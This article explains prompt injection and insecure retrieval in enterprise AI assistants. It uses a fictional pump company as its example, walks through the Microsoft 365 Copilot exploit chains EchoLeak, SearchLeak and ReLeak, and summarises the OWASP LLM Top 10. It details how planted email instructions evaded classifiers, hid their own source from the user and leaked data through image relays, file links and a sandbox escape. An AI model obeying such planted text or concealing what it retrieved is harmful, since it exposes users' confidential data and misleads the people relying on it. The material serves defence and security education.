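# Prompt injection and insecure retrieval in enterprise generative AI applications, and the OWASP guidance

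## How enterprise AI applications read documents, and why text can act as an instruction

A large language model is a program that generates text by continuing the text it receives. Prompt injection is text that makes such a model act against the intentions of the application's developer or user. It threatens applications that connect the model to material outsiders can write, such as incoming email, web pages or customer complaints. These applications can also fail through insecure retrieval, in which the search component that fetches company documents for the model gives users material they have no right to see. Both problems arise because an assistant that answers questions about a business has to search the business's files, and its owners usually want it to act on what it finds.

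OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation launched in 2001. Its volunteers produce free tools, standards and guidance for securing software. OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Wexley Pumps, a fictional company used here to illustrate the risks, sells industrial pumps and gives its staff a chat assistant. The assistant can search support tickets, which anyone can file through a form on the public website, and the internal wiki, which all employees can read and edit. It can also search HR files (salary letters, disciplinary records, sick notes), which only HR staff may open in the HR system itself. It can send email from the account of the employee using it.

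### From a document to an answer

Wexley's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it searches a document collection for passages relevant to a request and gives them to the model along with the request. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that RAG lets a company keep answers current by refreshing the search index, with less need to retrain the model. They divide the process into an offline phase, which prepares the documents, and an online phase, which runs each time someone asks a question.

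Suppose Priya, who works in customer service, asks the assistant what customers report about seal failures on the W40 pump. Most of the work behind her answer happened before she asked. During ingestion, software copied the tickets, wiki pages and HR files out of their home systems and converted them to plain text. This conversion tends to remove formatting, so white text on a white background, which a person can't see, becomes indistinguishable from the rest. Ingestion can also lose information about the documents. The ticket system records who filed each ticket, and the HR system records who may open each letter, but the index contains those facts only if the developer had them copied too.

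The software then split each document into chunks, passages that it stores and retrieves as single units. A short ticket may fit in one chunk, while a long manual yields hundreds. An embedding model, separate from the model that will write the answer, turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The software saved the embeddings in a vector store, a database that can find the ones closest to a query.

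When Priya's question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into numbers, and the vector store looks for chunks whose numbers point in nearly the same direction. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a query embedding q and a chunk embedding d,

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q · d multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the question is (0.8, 0.6) and a ticket about leaking seals is (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1, the score is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A chunk of the canteen menu at (−0.6, 0.8) scores zero. The store returns the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is a number that the developer picks.

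The formula doesn't account for who wrote a chunk or what the reader is allowed to see. It scores a stranger's ticket the same way as a page by Wexley's chief engineer, and a colleague's salary letter will score well whenever the question is about salaries. Another part of the application has to enforce any rules about trust or access.

Next the software assembles the context window, which is all the text a model is given at once, including instructions, the request, retrieved chunks and tool results. Priya's context window contains a paragraph by Wexley's developers describing the assistant's job, several chunks from the tickets and the wiki, and her question. The model produces an answer from this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

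Wexley's assistant is also an agent, an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. It acts through tool calls, which are requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as search a mailbox or send a message. OpenAI (2025) describes how these calls work in its guide to the harmony response format, the text layout on which it trained its gpt-oss models. The developer's message lists the available functions and their arguments. To call a function, the model generates a message that names the function as its recipient, gives the arguments as structured data, and ends with a special token. When the software detects that token, it stops the model's generation and runs the function. It then adds the result to the conversation as a new message and passes the whole conversation back to the model, which continues from there.

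The model only writes a request to send an email. Ordinary code then contacts the mail server, using whatever access the developer has given that code. If Priya asks the assistant to mail a summary to her manager, the model generates the address, subject and body from everything in the context window, including tickets written by strangers.

### One sequence of tokens

A developer who works with a chat model usually sees a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or assistant, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation of a software library for running language models, describes how the library converts the list into this sequence, using control tokens to mark where one speaker stops and another starts. The choice of control tokens is a convention, and two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B,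 use different ones.

Control tokens affect a model's behaviour because developers train models on text that contains them, and the wrong ones make a model perform much worse. But they are part of the same sequence as the other tokens, and the model continues from them as it does from any other text. Hugging Face notes that if the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

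The harmony guide shows a complete input of this kind, a single string containing, in order, the system text, developer instructions with function definitions, a user's question about the weather, the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's models are meant to follow this order of precedence: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A support ticket that reaches Wexley's model as a tool result should therefore have the least authority of anything in the context window. But if the developer has instead pasted the retrieved chunks into the user's message, the ticket has the same role label as Priya's own words.

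Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, used models' internal activations to measure how far role labels govern what a model does. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which label surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same, the classifier could learn only the label's effect on the activations. They then took text in the style of user requests from 200 real conversations and relabelled it as tool output. If the label were decisive, the classifier would have identified this text as tool output. Instead, across four open models, it assigned a probability of 76 to 88% to the user role and never more than 20% to the tool role.

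The misperception made attacks more likely to succeed. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, Ye and colleagues kept the hostile command constant and varied only the text around it. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, rose from 2% when the model registered the command least strongly as user text to 70% when it did so most strongly. Models seem to infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds. The measurements cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. In another test, most models ignored a plain command hidden in a web page, with success rates of 0 to 2%, although one small model followed it 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models recognizing familiar attacks from training, which would help little against unfamiliar wording.

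Developers can mark retrieved text with delimiters or add a sentence warning the model not to trust it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes these as useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, took the same position at a conference in June 2026, saying that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between system prompts, user queries and the content an agent retrieves (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

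### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the task and output something else, and the model followed it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack.

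SQL is the language in which programs query databases. In a vulnerable program, the code builds a query by gluing a visitor's input into a string of SQL. An attacker who types a quotation mark followed by a database command can close the intended value early, and the database then runs the rest as code. In Willison's example it deletes a table of users. The remedy is a parameterised query, which in its simplest form looks like this:

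`select * from users where username = ?`

The program supplies the query and the username as separate arguments, so the database treats the username as a value to look up, even if it contains quotation marks or commands.

Willison hoped for the same arrangement in language models, with the instruction in one parameter and the untrusted text in another. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted two such parameters, and that injection through the second still worked. Separate fields in the programming interface do little if the model does not keep their contents apart. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. In April 2023 he added to his original post that parameterised prompts looked extremely difficult,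 if not impossible, on the current architecture.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that the two attacks are conceptually different, although people with a background in web security often assume they are alike. Its author, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, places SQL injection in a family of faults in which a system executes data as an instruction. In these cases the machine processes data and instructions differently, so an engineer can enforce the difference, for example with a parameterised query. He argues that a language model has no comparable difference to enforce, because for the model there is only ever a "next token". Detecting attacks, training the model to prefer its instructions and marking the data as data all try to impose a distinction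 on a technology that does not have one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be.

He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component that a less privileged attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but if it is inherent, they have to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack instead. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

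The argument is weakest where it extends from present models to all future ones, and David C hedges that step himself with "may never" and "a good chance". Researchers are looking for architectures that would separate instructions from data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* lists typed regions of context and non-executable data blocks as candidates that are still open research. For the models that companies deploy now, the argument holds up well, and measurements of model internals by Ye and colleagues support it. A parameterised query is safe for every possible input, whereas training and labelling only lower the rate at which attacks succeed. That reduction is worth having, but a patient attacker can keep trying new wording until one attempt gets through.

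### Direct injection, indirect injection and their neighbours

Direct injection is prompt injection typed by the person using the application. For example, a Wexley employee might tell the assistant to ignore its developers' restrictions and print its confidential instructions. Because the attacker is the user, a well-built application limits the damage to what that person could have done anyway.

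Indirect injection is prompt injection placed in content the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, web page or ticket. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers generally assumed that the attacker would type the prompt. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. In the passive form, the attacker leaves text where a search will find it, on a public page, in a code repository or in a document collection. Text that visitors to a web page could not see still affected the Bing assistant in the browser's sidebar. In the active form, the attacker sends the text, for instance by email to a mailbox that an assistant processes. The paper also describes attackers who persuade users to copy and paste the hostile text themselves, which is hard to classify as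 direct or indirect injection.

Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations were qualitative and used models that are now long out of date, so they don't show how often an attack succeeds today. Their description of the threat is less dated. They argued that once an application retrieves untrusted text, processing that text is analogous to executing arbitrary code, and they foresaw assistants that would read a hostile email, gather personal data and email it out. David C gives a more everyday example, in which a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

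Both kinds differ from jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get past the safety rules that a model's maker has trained into it. Willison (2024) complained that people kept confusing the two. The blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, which is that an attack counts as prompt injection only if the application joins trusted text from its developer to untrusted text from someone else. An employee who coaxes Wexley's assistant into explaining how to make a poison has jailbroken the model but has not exposed any Wexley files.

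Usage varies, even among authorities. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that OWASP's 2025 list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The grouping is reasonable because both attacks work through crafted input, but it can mislead buyers. A vendor can advertise "prompt injection protection" for a product that blocks requests for poison recipes but may do nothing about malicious instructions in a support ticket.

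Corpus poisoning means adding or changing documents in a searchable collection so that retrieval serves an attacker's purpose. If the planted document contains instructions, the attack is also an indirect injection, but the document may contain only false facts. For example, someone could edit Wexley's wiki to give the W40 a safe working pressure of 40 bar when the true figure is 25. The assistant would find the page, report 40 bar and cite its source. It would have followed its developers' instructions, and a filter that looks for commands would find none.

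In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify these attacks by the point at which the attacker first acts. Of the 64 attack papers they reviewed, 42 fall under poisoning before retrieval and only one under the exploitation of retrieved context. The difference is partly due to the classification rule, which puts a paper under poisoning if its attack plants a command in the document collection. Even so, defending only against commands leaves a large part of the published attacks on RAG unaddressed.

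### Two failures in one assistant

Wexley's assistant can follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a support ticket. Suppose someone outside the company submits a plausible complaint about W40 seals through the support form. The complaint includes a few lines telling any AI system that reads it to collect confidential material and email it to an outside address. Days later, Priya asks her question. Because the ticket is about seals, it scores well in the search and is added to the model's context window. If the model treats the added lines as part of its task, it searches for the material and then calls the email function. The attack works without the attacker logging in or Priya doing anything careless. Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial assistant with access to company mail and files, have worked this way.

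The assistant can also show HR files to the wrong employee even without an attacker. Suppose the ingestion software read the HR system through an account that can open every file, and the index did not keep the access restrictions. Tom, a warehouse supervisor, asks what the company decided about pay this spring. The best match is a colleague's salary letter, and the assistant summarises it for him. The model followed its instructions, but the search should have used permission-aware retrieval, which returns only chunks the requesting user may read in the source system.

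Fixing one failure does not fix the other. A model that never obeyed an injected command would still have given Tom the letter. Xu and colleagues treat access control as a separate layer of defense because neither injection detection nor model training alone prevents the extraction of private documents. Correct permissions would keep HR files out of an attack that runs through Priya's account, but the hostile ticket could still make the assistant mail out anything Priya may read. If an HR manager asked the question about seals, the assistant could mail out the salary letters too. With both faults present, a question from any employee is enough to expose those letters.

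## How a single email or link took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a commercial counterpart to Wexley's assistant. It answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. Only people inside an organisation can use its Copilot, but anyone can email them. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers at security companies disclosed three vulnerabilities, named EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, that let an outsider's text make Copilot send company data to the outsider. Microsoft had fixed each one before the researchers published it.

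An attacker who gets a model to follow planted instructions still needs an exfiltration channel, a route for getting data out of the application. Wexley's assistant has an obvious one in its email function, but most chat windows also provide a less obvious one because they display images. To show an image, the browser requests it from the server named in the image's address, and the request includes the rest of the address. Suppose a hostile ticket makes the model end its answer with an image whose address consists of the attacker's server name followed by a colleague's salary. The browser sends the salary to that server when it tries to load the image. The attacker can then read it in the server's log, whether or not the server returns an image. This route would remain open even if Wexley removed the email function.

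Copilot had controls against such theft. A classifier looked for injected instructions before they reached the model, and a filter removed external links and images from the answers. The web page also had a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the domains the browser may load images from.

### An email that nobody has to open

Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. It released the details on 11 June, after Microsoft had dealt with the flaw, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). "Zero-click" means that the victim does not have to open or click anything the attacker sent, although the attack still requires the victim to use Copilot.

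Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the attack from the perspective of Aim Labs, which found it. Like the hostile ticket at Wexley, the email has no effect until an employee's question makes the search retrieve it. A short email would match only a narrow range of questions, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that would be split into many chunks. Each part had a heading that presented it as a guide to a routine subject, such as onboarding or leave of absence, followed by the same instructions. Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no figure for how often.

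Aim Labs had considered a subtler method, scattering stray characters through copies of the text. A language model can still read such a copy, but the copy's embedding changes. With one OpenAI embedding model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, less than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science". Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it could not predict the copies' embeddings and used the headings instead.

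Microsoft's classifier should have stopped the email before the model read it. Aim Labs got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI, assistants or Copilot. Such instructions are hard to detect because office email is full of requests, and Ravia adds that good training data on real injections is scarce.

The filter on Copilot's answers should have removed the attacker's address. Models write links and images in Markdown, a plain-text notation that the chat window converts into formatted text. Markdown allows more than one way of writing each. The filter recognised the common form, in which the address directly follows the link's text, but missed a form that puts the address on a separate line and refers to it by a label. The chat window converted both. The victim would still have had to click a link, but the filter also missed images written in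 the second form, and the browser loads images automatically.

The CSP prevented the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly. But Microsoft's list of permitted image sources included its own SharePoint, Teams and Bing domains, and some services on those domains fetch outside addresses on request. Aim Labs first found such a service in SharePoint, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service worked without an invitation. The browser sent its image request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server contacted the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

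Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee. But the email contained an instruction never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the answer. The attacker could obtain anything in the context window, including the chat history, retrieved files and messages, and details such as the user's name.

Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could have used against a language-model application. On the day it was disclosed, Willison (2025) described it as an extended variant of thefts already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions are defensible, because data theft through Markdown was already well known, but Ravia points out that earlier demonstrations had either needed the user to direct the assistant to a hostile source or strongly limited what could leak.

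### "LLM scope violation"

Ravia classes EchoLeak as indirect injection but considers that category too broad for designing defences. He proposes a narrower one, the LLM scope violation, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. EchoLeak's email came from outside the company and contained instructions for the model to pick out the most sensitive material from elsewhere in the conversation. Ravia's analogy from traditional security closely resembles David C's confused deputy.

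The argument for a new name is based on the precedent of "buffer overflow", a term that covers a family of memory faults. Once engineers had a term for one type, the stack overflow, they could develop a specific protection against it. That protection, the stack canary, is a marker value that reveals when a program has written past the end of its allotted space.

The new term directs attention to two things a developer can record, the source of an instruction and the source of the data. It is harder to determine whether the user consented. Suppose a customer emails Wexley to ask for a delivery date, and Priya asks the assistant to draft a reply. The outsider's email then causes the model to consult internal records, as it should. A rule that always blocked this would make the assistant useless for correspondence, but a more permissive rule would depend on working out what Priya wanted. Aim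 Labs also had a commercial reason to name the category, because it had developed a guardrail product against scope violations, which Ravia recommends in the same post.

### A link to a genuine Microsoft address

The data-security company Varonis published *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) on 15 June 2026. The paper describes an attack on Copilot Enterprise Search, which finds material in a company's mail, meetings and files. The attack starts with a link sent by email or chat. The link leads to Microsoft's own site, so tools that block suspicious domains would not normally block it.

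Like many search pages, this one accepted a query through a parameter in the link, called q. Copilot treated this text as a prompt and ran it as soon as the page opened. Varonis, which calls the technique parameter-to-prompt injection, had already used it against the consumer version of Copilot. *Reprompt* (Taler, 2026) describes that attack. Varonis's researchers were surprised that the technique also worked on the enterprise version, which was supposed to have additional guardrails.

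SearchLeak doesn't fit neatly into either direct or indirect injection. The employee submitted the text but had neither written nor read it. Because the text arrived as user input, even a model that always ranked its user's instructions above retrieved documents would have followed it. If the page had filled in the search box and waited for the employee to press a key, she would at least have had a chance to read the text first.

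The injected prompt instructed Copilot to find an email and put its title into the address of an image. To prevent this kind of leak, Microsoft wrapped Copilot's answers in code blocks, which make the browser show HTML tags as text instead of acting on them. But Copilot displays an answer while still generating it, and the wrapping was added only at the end. Before then, the browser processed the image tag as HTML and sent a request for the image, which contained the email's title. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

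The content security policy (CSP) was the remaining obstacle, but it allowed requests to Bing's domain. Bing's search-by-image feature takes an image address from the user, and Bing's servers fetch the image. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server, with the email's title in the address. This is a server-side request forgery, in which an outsider gets a server to make requests the outsider chooses. Web developers have known about this type of attack for more than a decade.

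Email titles can be sensitive because services often put one-time login codes in them. Copilot searches with the employee's own permissions, so the same method could also reach calendar entries and any SharePoint or OneDrive files the employee could open. Taler argues that the chain needed all three weaknesses. Without the search parameter, the attacker could not have put HTML into the answer. Earlier wrapping would have neutralised the HTML, and the CSP would have blocked the request if Bing had not relayed it. Repairing any one weakness would have stopped SearchLeak but left the other two open to other attacks.

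### Why SearchLeak has several severity ratings

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the company's official record of SearchLeak, labels the flaw Critical but scores it 6.5 out of 10 (medium). The label comes from Microsoft's own severity system, as The Next Web points out, while the score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula used across the industry. Varonis adopted the word "critical". The US National Vulnerability Database used the same formula as Microsoft but scored the flaw 7.5 (high).

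The two CVSS assessments differ in a single field. Both describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit easily over a network without an account, and that causes a high loss of confidentiality but does not let the attacker alter data or interrupt the service. Microsoft recorded that the victim has to take part. The database's analysts recorded no such need, as its change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows. The formula multiplies together factors for network access, complexity, privileges and user interaction, and the last of these is 0.62 if the victim must act and 0.85 if not:

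exploitability with a click = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.84

exploitability without one = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Adding the impact term, 3.60 in both cases, and rounding up to one decimal place gives 6.5 and 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) also attributes the difference to whether the attack requires user interaction. Microsoft's entry fits the attack better because SearchLeak needed a click. Neither score reflects how many files a company lets each employee open, which would largely determine the damage.

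### Three more exits from the same inbox

The team behind EchoLeak became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026 it published Simonovich (2026), *ReLeak*, which describes three more zero-click chains. The chains differ in how the data gets out, but each begins as EchoLeak did, when an employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question and Copilot retrieves an unread email with hidden instructions. Faisal (2026), *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, reports that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them.

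In one attack, Copilot put confidential information into an image address, the employee's browser loaded the image, and Bing's servers passed the data to the attacker. Antipov (2026) notes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even need to open the email") that SearchLeak had used a similar channel but needed at least one click.

A different chain exploited Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The email made Copilot save a document containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers contacted that address when they processed the file in the background, as they do with files in OneDrive and SharePoint. In Cato's tests, the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the document. A CSP can't block this request, because it governs what a browser loads and the request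 comes from a server.

The most direct attack chain used the code interpreter, a feature that lets Copilot run Python programs. The programs run in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, and Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that no network traffic enters or leaves it. Cato's researchers broke the isolation and had their code send data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw Critical, with a CVSS score of 8.6, revised from 7.4. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaws affected those products.

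Cato's researchers directed AI agents to help find the weak points. The agents generated test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts, work that an attacker could also automate.

| Chain | Entry | Data reached | Exit | User action | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Retrieved email | Anything in the context window | Image address, relayed by Teams | Asks Copilot a question | Before disclosure on 11 June 2025 |
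| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Search parameter in a link | Mail, calendar and files the user can open | Image address, relayed by Bing | Clicks the link | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (CVE-2026-124115) | Retrieved email | Data the user can open | Image address, relayed by Bing | Asks Copilot a question | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, files (CVE-2026-124132) | Retrieved email | Data the user can open | Link in a generated file, contacted by Microsoft's servers | Asks Copilot a question | 11 November 2026 |
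| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Retrieved email | Data the user can open | Direct connection from the sandbox | Asks Copilot a question | 17 September 2026 |

Microsoft made the fixes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak, but customers could limit the damage by restricting what each employee could open. After SearchLeak, ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* recommended that administrators reassess those permissions.

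### Whether too little has changed

Cato, quoted by Faisal, says that "too little progress has been made" in the eighteen months since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products and benefits if customers believe this. However, Microsoft's repairs are independent evidence that the flaws existed, and the order of those repairs gives some indication of whether Cato's verdict is fair.

The history of Bing as an exit route supports Cato's argument. Bing's domain was on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025, and SearchLeak used it a year later. Microsoft recorded SearchLeak as fully mitigated on 4 June 2026, but Cato reported another leak through Bing at most eleven weeks later, and Microsoft took at least about three months to close it. The two attacks may have used different Bing functions, but both, like EchoLeak, relied on a permitted domain with a service that fetches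 any address it receives. Taler had advised defenders in June to check their lists for such domains.

Other researchers found more ways to get data out of Copilot. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a web page preview feature that removed image tags but could still load outside images, for example as backgrounds set in a style sheet. Lahav's *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes an attack that used a malicious document to escape the sandbox. The attacker could then send prompts into the victim's session, read the replies and decide what to ask next. In August 2026 Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's persistent memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*.

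There is even less sign of progress in keeping malicious instructions out. Microsoft changed its protections after EchoLeak, Antipov writes, but Copilot could still treat instructions in an untrusted email as part of its task. This fits David C's argument that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Copilot had also gained new abilities, and two of them, writing files and running code, became ways to get data out.

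Some of the evidence favours Microsoft. It took up to five months to repair EchoLeak but closed the sandbox flaw within 50 days of Cato's first report. Disclosures also leave out failed attacks, so they cannot show whether Copilot has become harder to attack, and a team using AI agents to run its trials might find more holes even in a more secure product. Cato's complaint is therefore strongest as a criticism of Microsoft's method. Microsoft closed individual routes for taking data out after researchers reported them, while outside email could still steer the model and permitted domains could still relay its output. Design rules that close whole classes of these routes would work without having to recognise the hostile email.

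### Evidence of real attacks

All three disclosures are demonstrations by researchers at companies that sell security products. Microsoft said nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published ReLeak.

Microsoft's record for SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No", but it dates from eleven days before Varonis made the technique public. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, wrote after the disclosure that there were no reports of active exploitation. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* reproduces an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which also entered "none" for exploitation. The one public exploit that CVEfeed lists for the flaw, on GitHub, is described as an archive of Chinese technology news digests.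 An automated search had evidently picked it up because it mentioned the flaw's number.

The absence of known victims is weaker evidence that nobody was attacked than it would be for software that companies run themselves. The stolen data passed through Microsoft's services, so a customer's network monitoring would show either traffic to a familiar domain or nothing. EchoLeak also kept the hostile email out of Copilot's list of sources. Taler considers such attacks extremely difficult for security teams to detect. Microsoft is better placed than its customers to search its server records, so the assurance that nobody used EchoLeak depends largely on how thoroughly Microsoft looked.

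## The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications and how it ranks risks

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications describes ten kinds of risk in software built on language models, with attack scenarios and recommended mitigations for each. It has entries for both of Wexley's faults, the assistant that follows instructions in a stranger's ticket and the search that shows Tom a colleague's salary letter. Hundreds of security practitioners contribute to it through OWASP's GenAI Security Project. Companies cite the list's identifiers, such as LLM01 for prompt injection, in audit findings and supplier questionnaires.

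### Three editions

OWASP released the first edition on 1 August 2023 and a revision, version 1.1, that October. The next edition has 2025 in its title, but its revision history dates it to 18 November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). The current edition is dated 3 August 2026 on its download page (OWASP, 2026) and 4 August in Infosecurity Magazine. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* ("a full overview"), noticed that OWASP's landing page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. The project's resources page is a better place to check which edition is current.

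The 2025 edition added System Prompt Leakage and Vector and Embedding Weaknesses. To keep the number at ten, OWASP merged Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption and divided Insecure Plugin Design between Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells testing tools, traces these changes through all three editions. In 2026 OWASP kept the ten categories, renamed one and reranked eight. It added newer attack techniques to existing entries because it thought narrow new categories would fragment the list.

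| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | 2023 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM06 | Confidential data reaches a channel nobody authorised |
| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM08 | The application lets a misbehaving model do damage |
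| LLM04 | Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM05 | A model, dataset or software package from outside is not what it claims to be |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM03 | Someone tampers with data used for training, embedding or retrieval |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM04 | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, disrupts the service or lets someone clone the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 | A person or program acts on a credible but wrong answer |
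| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 | – | Users extract or reconstruct text the application meant to hide |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | – | The search layer leaks documents or returns manipulated ones |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM02 | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |

An identifier such as "LLM06" is now ambiguous without a year, since it means Excessive Agency in a 2025 audit but Unbounded Consumption in the current list. Unbounded Consumption climbed further than Excessive Agency, and Improper Output Handling fell further still, although Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* calls the rise of Excessive Agency the biggest move on the list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* links the update to the growing use of agents and RAG.

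### What goes in and what comes out: LLM01, LLM03 and LLM10

OWASP's definition of prompt injection (LLM01) covers input from attackers and legitimate users, including input that people can't see or read. The input can reach the model through retrieved documents, tool results, images, audio, the model's intermediate reasoning or its stored memory. An instruction saved to memory in one session can affect later ones. The 2026 revision placed instructions hidden in images and sound under this entry. It also states that language models have no clean equivalent of the parameterised query, as Willison and David C had argued.

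OWASP considers it most effective to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit in advance what the model may do and where its output may go. According to Eric's entry-by-entry review of the mitigations, LLM01 recommends least privilege, which means giving each component only the access its job requires, and human approval for high-risk actions. Dave Hayes of the identity-software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that the previous edition was still written with some hope that a model could resist being fooled, while the new one is based on the assumption that every model will be fooled.

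The change is one of emphasis, because OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* already recommended that developers enforce authorisation in the systems that receive a model's requests, rather than let the model decide whether an action is allowed. It also recommended complete mediation, which means checking every request against the security policy. For an application that posts to social media, it put the user's approval inside the posting function, where a manipulated model can't skip it.

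Excessive Agency, now LLM03, covers anything that lets a model's unexpected or manipulated output cause damage, regardless of what made the model malfunction. OWASP names three root causes. An assistant has excessive functionality if it only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail. It has excessive permissions if it only reads a database but connects through an account that can delete records. It has excessive autonomy if it carries out a high-impact action without anyone confirming it. Wexley's assistant has at least excessive autonomy, because it can email outside addresses without Priya's approval.

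The 2026 advice is to give the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. Credentials belong in ordinary code that the model cannot change, and a policy engine with fixed rules should check each privileged call again just before it runs. The entry also refers readers to OWASP's separate list for agents for cases where the model acts on its own.

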